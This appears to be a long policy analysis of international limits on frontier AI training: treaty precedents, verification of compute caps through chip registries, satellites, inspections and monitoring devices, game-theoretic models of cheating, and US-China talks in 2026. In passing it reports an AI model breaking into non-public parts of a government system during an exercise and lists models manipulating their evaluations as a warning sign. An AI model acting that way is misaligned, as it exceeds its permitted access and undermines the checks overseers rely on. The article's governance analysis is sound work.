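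It also matters who is ahead when a limit begins. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let America keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one team of researchers concludes from this that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. A training cap agreed now could lock in such an advantage. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar complaint by giving poorer countries money and ten extra years to comply.

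Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT limits a threat that already exists, whereas their draft treaty would prevent one from arising. They prefer the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. States agreed to that ban before any army had used such lasers widely, but few armies wanted them much. The ban is therefore better evidence that states can act early than that they will give up a technology they strongly want.

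The two research pauses that held also had a planned way to end. Berg's letter asked for a conference within months, and the White House lifted its funding pause once it had a review policy. Both pauses ended when replacement rules had been written, and it is much easier to establish that such rules exist than that a technology has become safe. Major treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight treaty regimes, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that sets a condition for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly set out how a single state can leave.

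Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising a cap on training compute. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data center build so far took. The fixed period would give an AI treaty a deadline similar to Asilomar's. It would also give developers a date to prepare for, and weapons laboratories had a lot ready when the pause in nuclear testing ended in 1961.

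## Whether limits on AI development can be verified

Anyone checking a limit on AI has to watch the equipment and people that a training run needs, because a run, unlike a nuclear test, produces no tremor or fallout for a foreign government to detect. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an ideal scheme would show one country that another is following the agreed rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets, but nobody has built one. Governments can already find most very large data centers and could send inspectors to count the chips inside, but they have no dependable way to confirm what the chips are computing.

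### Why proposals aim at chips

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and many chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford group by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments could not track these companies' output, they could halt production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

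Large training runs also need a lot of chips for a long time. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick for other AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Developers typically get about 40% of that speed in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the size of a run by the number of chips times this rate gives its length:

- 16 chips need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations.
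- 100,000 chips need 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁶.

(The drafters of MIRI's treaty get two years for the 16 chips because they assume a less precise number format, in which an H100 is twice as fast, and slightly better use of the chips.)

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | How visible the site is from outside |
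|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 500 years | Not distinctive |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |

At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion.

Lower limits are harder to verify. In a month, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, but it would need eight years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's order required a report. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to police than MIRI's, but it would allow training runs a thousand times larger, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

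### Chip registries

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large stock of undeclared ones. An agreement needs both checks because a country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker one.

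A registry would help officials detect undeclared chips. Each new AI chip would be registered at the factory, and officials would track it through packaging and sale to a data center. This requires no new technology, but chipmakers and their host governments would have to cooperate. The records would show how fast each company or military was adding chips, but not what it was computing with them.

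Chips that have already been sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a closer search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

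Response times could also help verify where chips are. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers, and several servers could narrow the area. The owner would reveal only a rough location, without admitting foreign inspectors to the building. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore think the method probably needs better chip security first.

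*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines the same technique as a way to enforce American export controls. Large-scale smuggling undermines those controls and would also be a problem for a treaty's registry.

### Satellites and power records

A data center with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on a building of its size. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the host country's permission. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel.

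Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily see a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine can have one too. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that size, few enough for inspectors to check each one. A site with a hundredth of that load is hard to distinguish from millions of other commercial customers.

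Both methods are available now, although foreign officials would need a utility's cooperation to see its records. These methods reveal few secrets beyond a site's existence and approximate size, which governments already spy on one another to learn.

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. Their 10-megawatt limit relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centers.

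### Inspectors and cloud companies

Inspectors could start work as soon as a country let them in. They would count the chips, install cameras to make sure no one removed any, and check that idle machines were switched off. Because 100,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in 29 days, an inspector who came every three months could miss it entirely, but more frequent visits would give foreign spies more opportunities.

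In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. An AI treaty would involve similar bargaining. Harack and colleagues suggest building AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors would see less of it.

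An inspector looking at a rack of chips can't tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, but can much more easily confirm that it has no power. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a limit on training, though it would harm the owner and its customers much more.

Cloud companies can reveal more about how chips are used, because they already record who rents how many chips, and for how long, for billing. A law could require them to check customers' identities and report anyone renting enough computing power for a large training run. Reporting could begin within months of the law passing, and would reveal customers' names and spending but not their code. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers but never finalized it. The main gap is that Google and other developers with their own data centers would be reporting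 on themselves, and a rival government might not believe them.

Inspectors could test such reports by adding up chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A 10²⁴ run uses about 700,000, so the owner would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours to prove that it had not done such a run. A 10²⁶ run uses about 69 million, so the owner could rule one out by accounting for only about a fifth of the total. A low limit leaves very little room for measurement error, even in data centers open to inspection.

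### Devices that check the computation

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which hides data from outsiders while the chip works and can produce a signed record of the code that ran. Baker and colleagues think checks built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. However, China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues expect any new built-in mechanism to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

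Separate devices attached to existing machines are more promising in the short term. Network taps could record traffic between chips, and power sensors could measure how hard the chips were working. One design that Harack and colleagues describe works roughly like this:

1. Equipment on the data center's network makes a "cryptographic commitment" to the traffic, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but lets anyone check later whether a copy is genuine.
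2. The owner sends the code, data and model in encrypted form to a neutral data center that both countries have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment, then test whether the work complied with the rules.
4. Each government receives the result of the test and nothing else.

The neutral data center could also rerun a random sample of the owner's declared jobs. If 5% of the declarations were false, rerunning 60 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

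This design would protect secrets well if it worked, but a single break-in at the neutral data center could expose everyone's files, which would be among the most valuable in the world. Harack and colleagues list the center's security among the problems that still need research. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Engineers have started to build parts of the system. *AI Verification is needed*, a 2026 post by the British hardware company Amodo, describes its pilot of network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is testing similar tools on racks of H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. These tests cover only a few racks, which hold far fewer than 100,000 chips. Both companies would benefit if governments bought such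 tools, so the published failures will be especially useful.

A simpler version would confirm only that a data center was running approved models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. In the simplest training method, each machine working on a model with 100 billion parameters might have to share 200 gigabytes of updates at every step, while a written answer takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart propose fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but very slow connections to anything outside. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

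Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in inference-only verification, which could support a global pause on training. She warns against relying on it alone, because verifying that training stays within agreed limits would allow some training to continue. Verifying such limits is technically harder, but a government might accept them even if it would refuse a ban.

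### Whistleblowers

Employees may notice a secret project that satellites and sensors can't find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple and ready to use. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to about 18%. Developers that let AI do more of the work may need fewer people, which would make whistleblowing less effective.

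The 1% figure is an illustration, and it would be much lower where informants fear prison or worse. The defector who exposed the Soviet germ weapons program came forward only after it had run for well over a decade. Whistleblowers can also reveal trade secrets unrelated to any violation. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest private channels with a narrow scope, through which an employee could report an undeclared training run to inspectors without handing over the model.

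### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A limit on training compute would not stay effective for long, even if compute could be measured perfectly, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's researchers assume, a model that takes 100,000 H100s running for a month to train today would take about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two. Soon after that, the cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the building would shrink further.

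Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep pace, but the rule would then cover more companies and universities, and inspectors would have more sites to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Monitoring declared chips would become more expensive but could still work.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes training compute a misleading measure of a model's abilities. The smaller model can inherit abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. A rule could count the larger model's compute as well, but regulators would then need to know where the training data came from.

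Developers also improve models after the main training run by training them further on particular skills and letting them use more computation on each question. A model that uses a hundred times as many operations on a hard problem may solve it when a quicker attempt would fail, yet those operations don't add to its training total. MIRI's draft treaty separately limits the further training of existing models, but it has no similar cap on how much computation a model may use to answer a question.

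Limits on automated AI research may be the hardest to verify. A company could obey a limit on training runs while using thousands of copies of its existing model to search for better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang" of unused improvements, which would carry the same risk of a sudden jump after the delay as a stockpile of chips. He wants companies to report how they divide all their computing power, including the share used for AI research, and to have outside auditors check the reports.

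*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to verify that a company has shifted compute away from making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used and which code or model it ran. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not advance capabilities. In the paper's example, a company racing ahead spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable, while a company that has slowed down spends 20% on this and 51% on serving customers. An auditor would need access to sensitive logs, but the public would see little more than percentages.

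The classification is difficult because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any mixed project as capabilities work. They admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work. However, they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that were 6% of all the compute at a company with a million H100s, it could hide the use of 60,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in seven weeks.

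### How long a working system would take to build

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. They found one method especially promising, a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, inside a case designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, on December 1, 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, still found that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. The survey's finding doesn't refute the estimate, which assumed strong political support that never came.

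Harack and colleagues were more optimistic in July 2025. They judged that rules on data center computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They thought devices attached to existing machines might take as little as several months of focused work. The same month, Baker and colleagues expected that attackers could probably get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers made substantial progress, which they did not date. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, likewise says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

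Daley doubts that better technology will settle whether limits can be verified, because solving one problem can worsen another. More precise monitoring catches more violations but also reveals more about a rival's legitimate work. If engineers blur the data to keep that work secret, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more intrusive checks.

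Researchers also disagree about small data centers. Harack and colleagues say their approach would work even if algorithms improved rapidly and developers could train large models across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to have trouble finding those sites. Both may be right, since a country that tracks every new chip from the factory needs to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Millions of untracked chips are already in use, and the number grows with each year of delay, which is a good reason to start a registry now, even for governments that haven't decided whether they want a limit.

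No verification system will catch every violation, but Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement only has to make detection likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, for compliance to be the better choice. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of detection is above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). When the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is 50%. If the government expects superintelligence to be worth nine times what it would lose by getting caught, the threshold is 90%, and inspectors must detect the cheating before the training run ends.

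David (in Somerville) expects that if countries agreed to pause training now, owners would have to switch off their data centers, and inspectors and satellites would check that they had. Governments could therefore verify a crude halt at large, known sites fairly soon. Better verification tools would let the owners switch the data centers back on. Until then, hospitals, offices and AI companies' other customers would lose service along with the researchers, so few governments would choose such a halt except in an emergency.

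## Whether the United States and China would agree to limits and keep to them

Better inspections would help only if the United States and China wanted a limit. In mid-September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed slowing AI down, and a Chinese spokesman answered American calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering". Less than two weeks later the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has promised to restrain any developer. Whether they would ever do so depends largely on what each expects to gain from racing.

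### The payoff from cheating

Suppose each country can either hold back or race, and scores the results as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspections, racing pays better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3.

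Suppose they agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*. A cheater gets 4 if undetected but 1 if caught, because the other country then starts racing too. The average payoff from cheating is therefore 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Holding back gives 3, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one third. Holding back would still be better if inspectors missed six violations out of ten.

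A one-third chance of detection is a low threshold, but it assumes that inspectors catch the cheater before it gains anything. If a caught cheater keeps a head start worth *h* points, *p* has to exceed 1 ÷ (3 − *h*) to deter cheating. A one-point head start raises the threshold to one half. With a two-point head start, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating, because a caught cheater does as well as an honest country.

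Inspections reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Even with inspections, a government that is sure its rival will cheat should race. If it puts the chance of its rival keeping the deal at *r*, it does better by holding back when *r* is above (1 − *p*) ÷ 2*p*.

| Chance of catching a cheater | Confidence a government needs that its rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 34% | 97% |
| 40% | 75% |
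| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 13% |

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The figures support her view that this confidence needn't come from trust. With an 80% chance of catching a cheater, a government could sensibly hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

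### If the winner can lose control

The payoff of 4 is correct only if the winner of the race controls what it has built. If racing instead leads to an uncontrollable AI with probability *d*, and each country's payoff is then −20, a country that cheats without being caught expects 4(1 − *d*) − 20*d*, or 4 − 24*d*. When *d* is above about 4%, this is less than 3, and neither country would want to cheat on an honest partner, even with no inspectors.

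A country might still join a race that its rival had started. At a 5% risk of disaster, its expected payoff is −1 if it holds back while the rival races and −0.05 if it joins in, because it faces the same danger either way. This changes only if a two-sided race is more dangerous than a one-sided one. If haste doubled the risk to 10%, the expected payoff from joining would be −1.1, slightly worse than the −1 from staying out.

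Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, *d*, and those estimates may differ. If Washington put the risk at 10% and Beijing at 1%, Beijing would still expect a payoff of 3.76 from cheating, and Washington would have good reason to insist on inspections. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the same danger could therefore help a deal as much as better sensors would. This is a good argument for talks about how to test models, even between governments that don't intend to slow down.

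### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but produced no joint commitment. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement defined no terms and included no way to verify compliance, and neither country is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

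During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought such talks would serve the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Negotiators can therefore trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

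In the same month, while several company heads were calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the two countries agree on a "speed limit" for AI. In the same letter, he repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both leaders rejected the idea. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

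China's reply was less definite. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was attacking the Americans' framing and did not say whether China would slow down. When a reporter asked about the slowdown calls again the next day, he said that AI's speed made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes his view that no country or company can find solutions alone. China had not endorsed the American proposal, but it had not ruled out setting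 its own limit.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day. But the two governments published almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In them, the governments said they would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for reporting incidents.

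Even these texts differ on what the dialogue is about. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials also see different roles for the talks. Asked whether a bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

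### What Shenzhen produced

The November exchange was supposed to fill in the details. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

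Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the incident channel still had no public definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing on who would staff it or what either government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning. These gaps matter because AI models can intrude on foreign government systems. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and OpenAI might not have told Washington in time for anyone to explain.

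A communication channel is also useful only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met on November 19, and the two sides gave different accounts of the meeting. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under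 human control".

If Bessent is right, the leaders extended the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other major operations. That would be a real step, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by software would count as involved. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and without a Chinese text Beijing could later deny that it agreed. On the day Bessent spoke, the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

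BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on guardrails, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one confirms it. Any separate session of the dialogue in November seems to have gone unreported in English. So the known results of the autumn's diplomacy are a channel with no published rules and a military promise that only one side has described. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

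### Three approaches to a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

If a freeze locks in America's lead, restraint may be worth only 2 points to China in the game instead of 3. China would then need to face a two-in-three chance of being caught before complying became its better choice. A threat could lower the detection rate needed. If restraint were still worth 3 points and Washington could reduce China's payoff from open racing from 1 to 0, a caught cheater would have more to lose, and inspectors would need to catch only one violation in four.

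Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to restrict, and it already does. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the H200, and Bessent conceded that Chinese orders for it had been few because China was building its own. The threat of withholding chips weakens as China learns to do without them. The threat also needs to come with an offer to ease the controls in return for signing, since a government that expects the same controls whether or not it signs gains nothing from signing. Amodei's letter had this weakness, because he asked China to slow down and still go without the chips.

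Wagman would have governments negotiate over when to brake, and leave the general speed of AI alone. They would agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous ability is approaching. Her candidates include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
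- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development practices that leave humans less able to see what models are doing

If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before it arrived. Wagman thinks the United States and China could accept this without agreeing on censorship, surveillance or military use, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems.

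A limit triggered by warning signs is more attractive than a permanent cap because it restricts no one until a sign appears. But most of the signs are visible only inside a company, and each government would want thresholds that the other would reach first. The UN's scientific panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A trigger based on absolute computing power, for example, would stop American developers first, whereas one based on growth might stop a Chinese company that was trying to catch up.

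Anti-money-laundering work, the field Wagman comes from, offers a partial model for penalties. The Financial Action Task Force, to which both countries belong, cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of states with weak controls. Banks treat customers in listed countries with suspicion, and governments work hard to get off the lists. A similar system for AI would work only if companies and investors cared about a failed review in the same way.

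Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) make the least ambitious of the three proposals in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*. They think the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would have the two countries begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, expected the leaders to consider principles for keeping AI from non-state actors who might attack banks or power grids. Amodei's minimum was a promise by both countries not to use AI to develop biological weapons, which they have already renounced by treaty.

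Such talks would not stop a race and could make one look safer than it is, but no other approach resembles what the governments are doing. The talks might also bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, and a pact on warning signs could hardly start without that.

### Why China might accept limits

The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an AI it can't control. In September Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, called AI a direct threat to the party's control and asked for more oversight of it. Guo spoke that month of keeping AI from getting out of control, and according to Xinhua, Xi asked at the Shenzhen meeting that humans always control it. Guo and Xi both treated loss of control as a real danger, though neither remark commits China to a limit.

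Chinese researchers share the concern. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology at the advisory firm DGA, says that those working on AI safety worry about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that their discussions are very sophisticated.

China may also have more to gain than the United States from mutual restraint. Suppose the winner of an unrestrained race gets 4 and the loser gets nothing, and China's smaller stock of chips gives it a one-in-five chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.8 to China and 3.2 to the United States. Mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, would be much better than racing for China and slightly worse for the United States. But if racing also carries a 1% risk of losing control of AI, with the same 20-point loss as before, its value to the United States falls to just under 3, making restraint slightly better for both countries.

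Chinese officials already decide which chatbots can launch and rarely have to defend themselves in court, so they would find it easier than American officials to make companies obey limits.

### Why China might refuse

Many people in China see a slowdown as another attempt to hold the country back. "China does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments," said Chen of the Asia Group, who thinks Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's letter an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". An engineer at DeepSeek compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

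American policy has made this interpretation easy to reach. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten its controls further and think this will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency.

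A cap would also disrupt Chinese companies' specialty, cheap models with published weights, because a serious agreement would probably have to restrict publication. Triolo says ordinary Chinese people are mostly enthusiastic about AI and hear little about existential threats, so Xi would face no public demand for a pause.

China would prefer to write AI rules in a forum where it has more support. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. A bilateral deal with the United States would be in tension with China's claim to speak for countries that the leading powers leave out.

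Most of these objections are to a US-designed limit that preserves an American lead. They are weaker against a limit that would let China catch up to an agreed level before it applied to both countries, much as the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time. But the United States would then have to give up its lead, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

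### Whether Washington would agree

The United States has refused more plainly than China. Trump said Amodei's letter "won't stop our progress", and told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He has also changed his mind about AI before. He revoked Biden's order but later had the NSA test models.

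A government that thinks it is winning the AI race will hold back only if it comes to fear what it is racing to build. The summer's break-ins did not give Trump that fear, though they did give it to several of the people building the models. A worse incident might persuade him, but a badly frightened government may also decide that it needs to get the strongest AI first.

### How well each has kept its promises

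Agreements between the two countries have a mixed record. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, although the drop had begun in 2014. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said China was violating the deal.

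In January 2020 China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics later calculated that China had bought none of the extra amount. The pandemic was part of the reason.

Outsiders could detect both failures fairly easily, since security firms track hackers and governments publish trade figures. But while a caught cheater in the game loses the benefits of the deal, China lost little in either case. For an AI agreement, the two countries would need to settle the penalties beforehand, while both still wanted a deal.

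Chinese negotiators also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep to a deal. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Inspections offer no protection against a partner that leaves openly. A deal could reduce this risk by having both countries accept limits for a few months at a time and renew them only if each was satisfied, so neither would lose much if the other left. The drawback is that researchers would have only a few months at a time to work on safety, with no guarantee of more.
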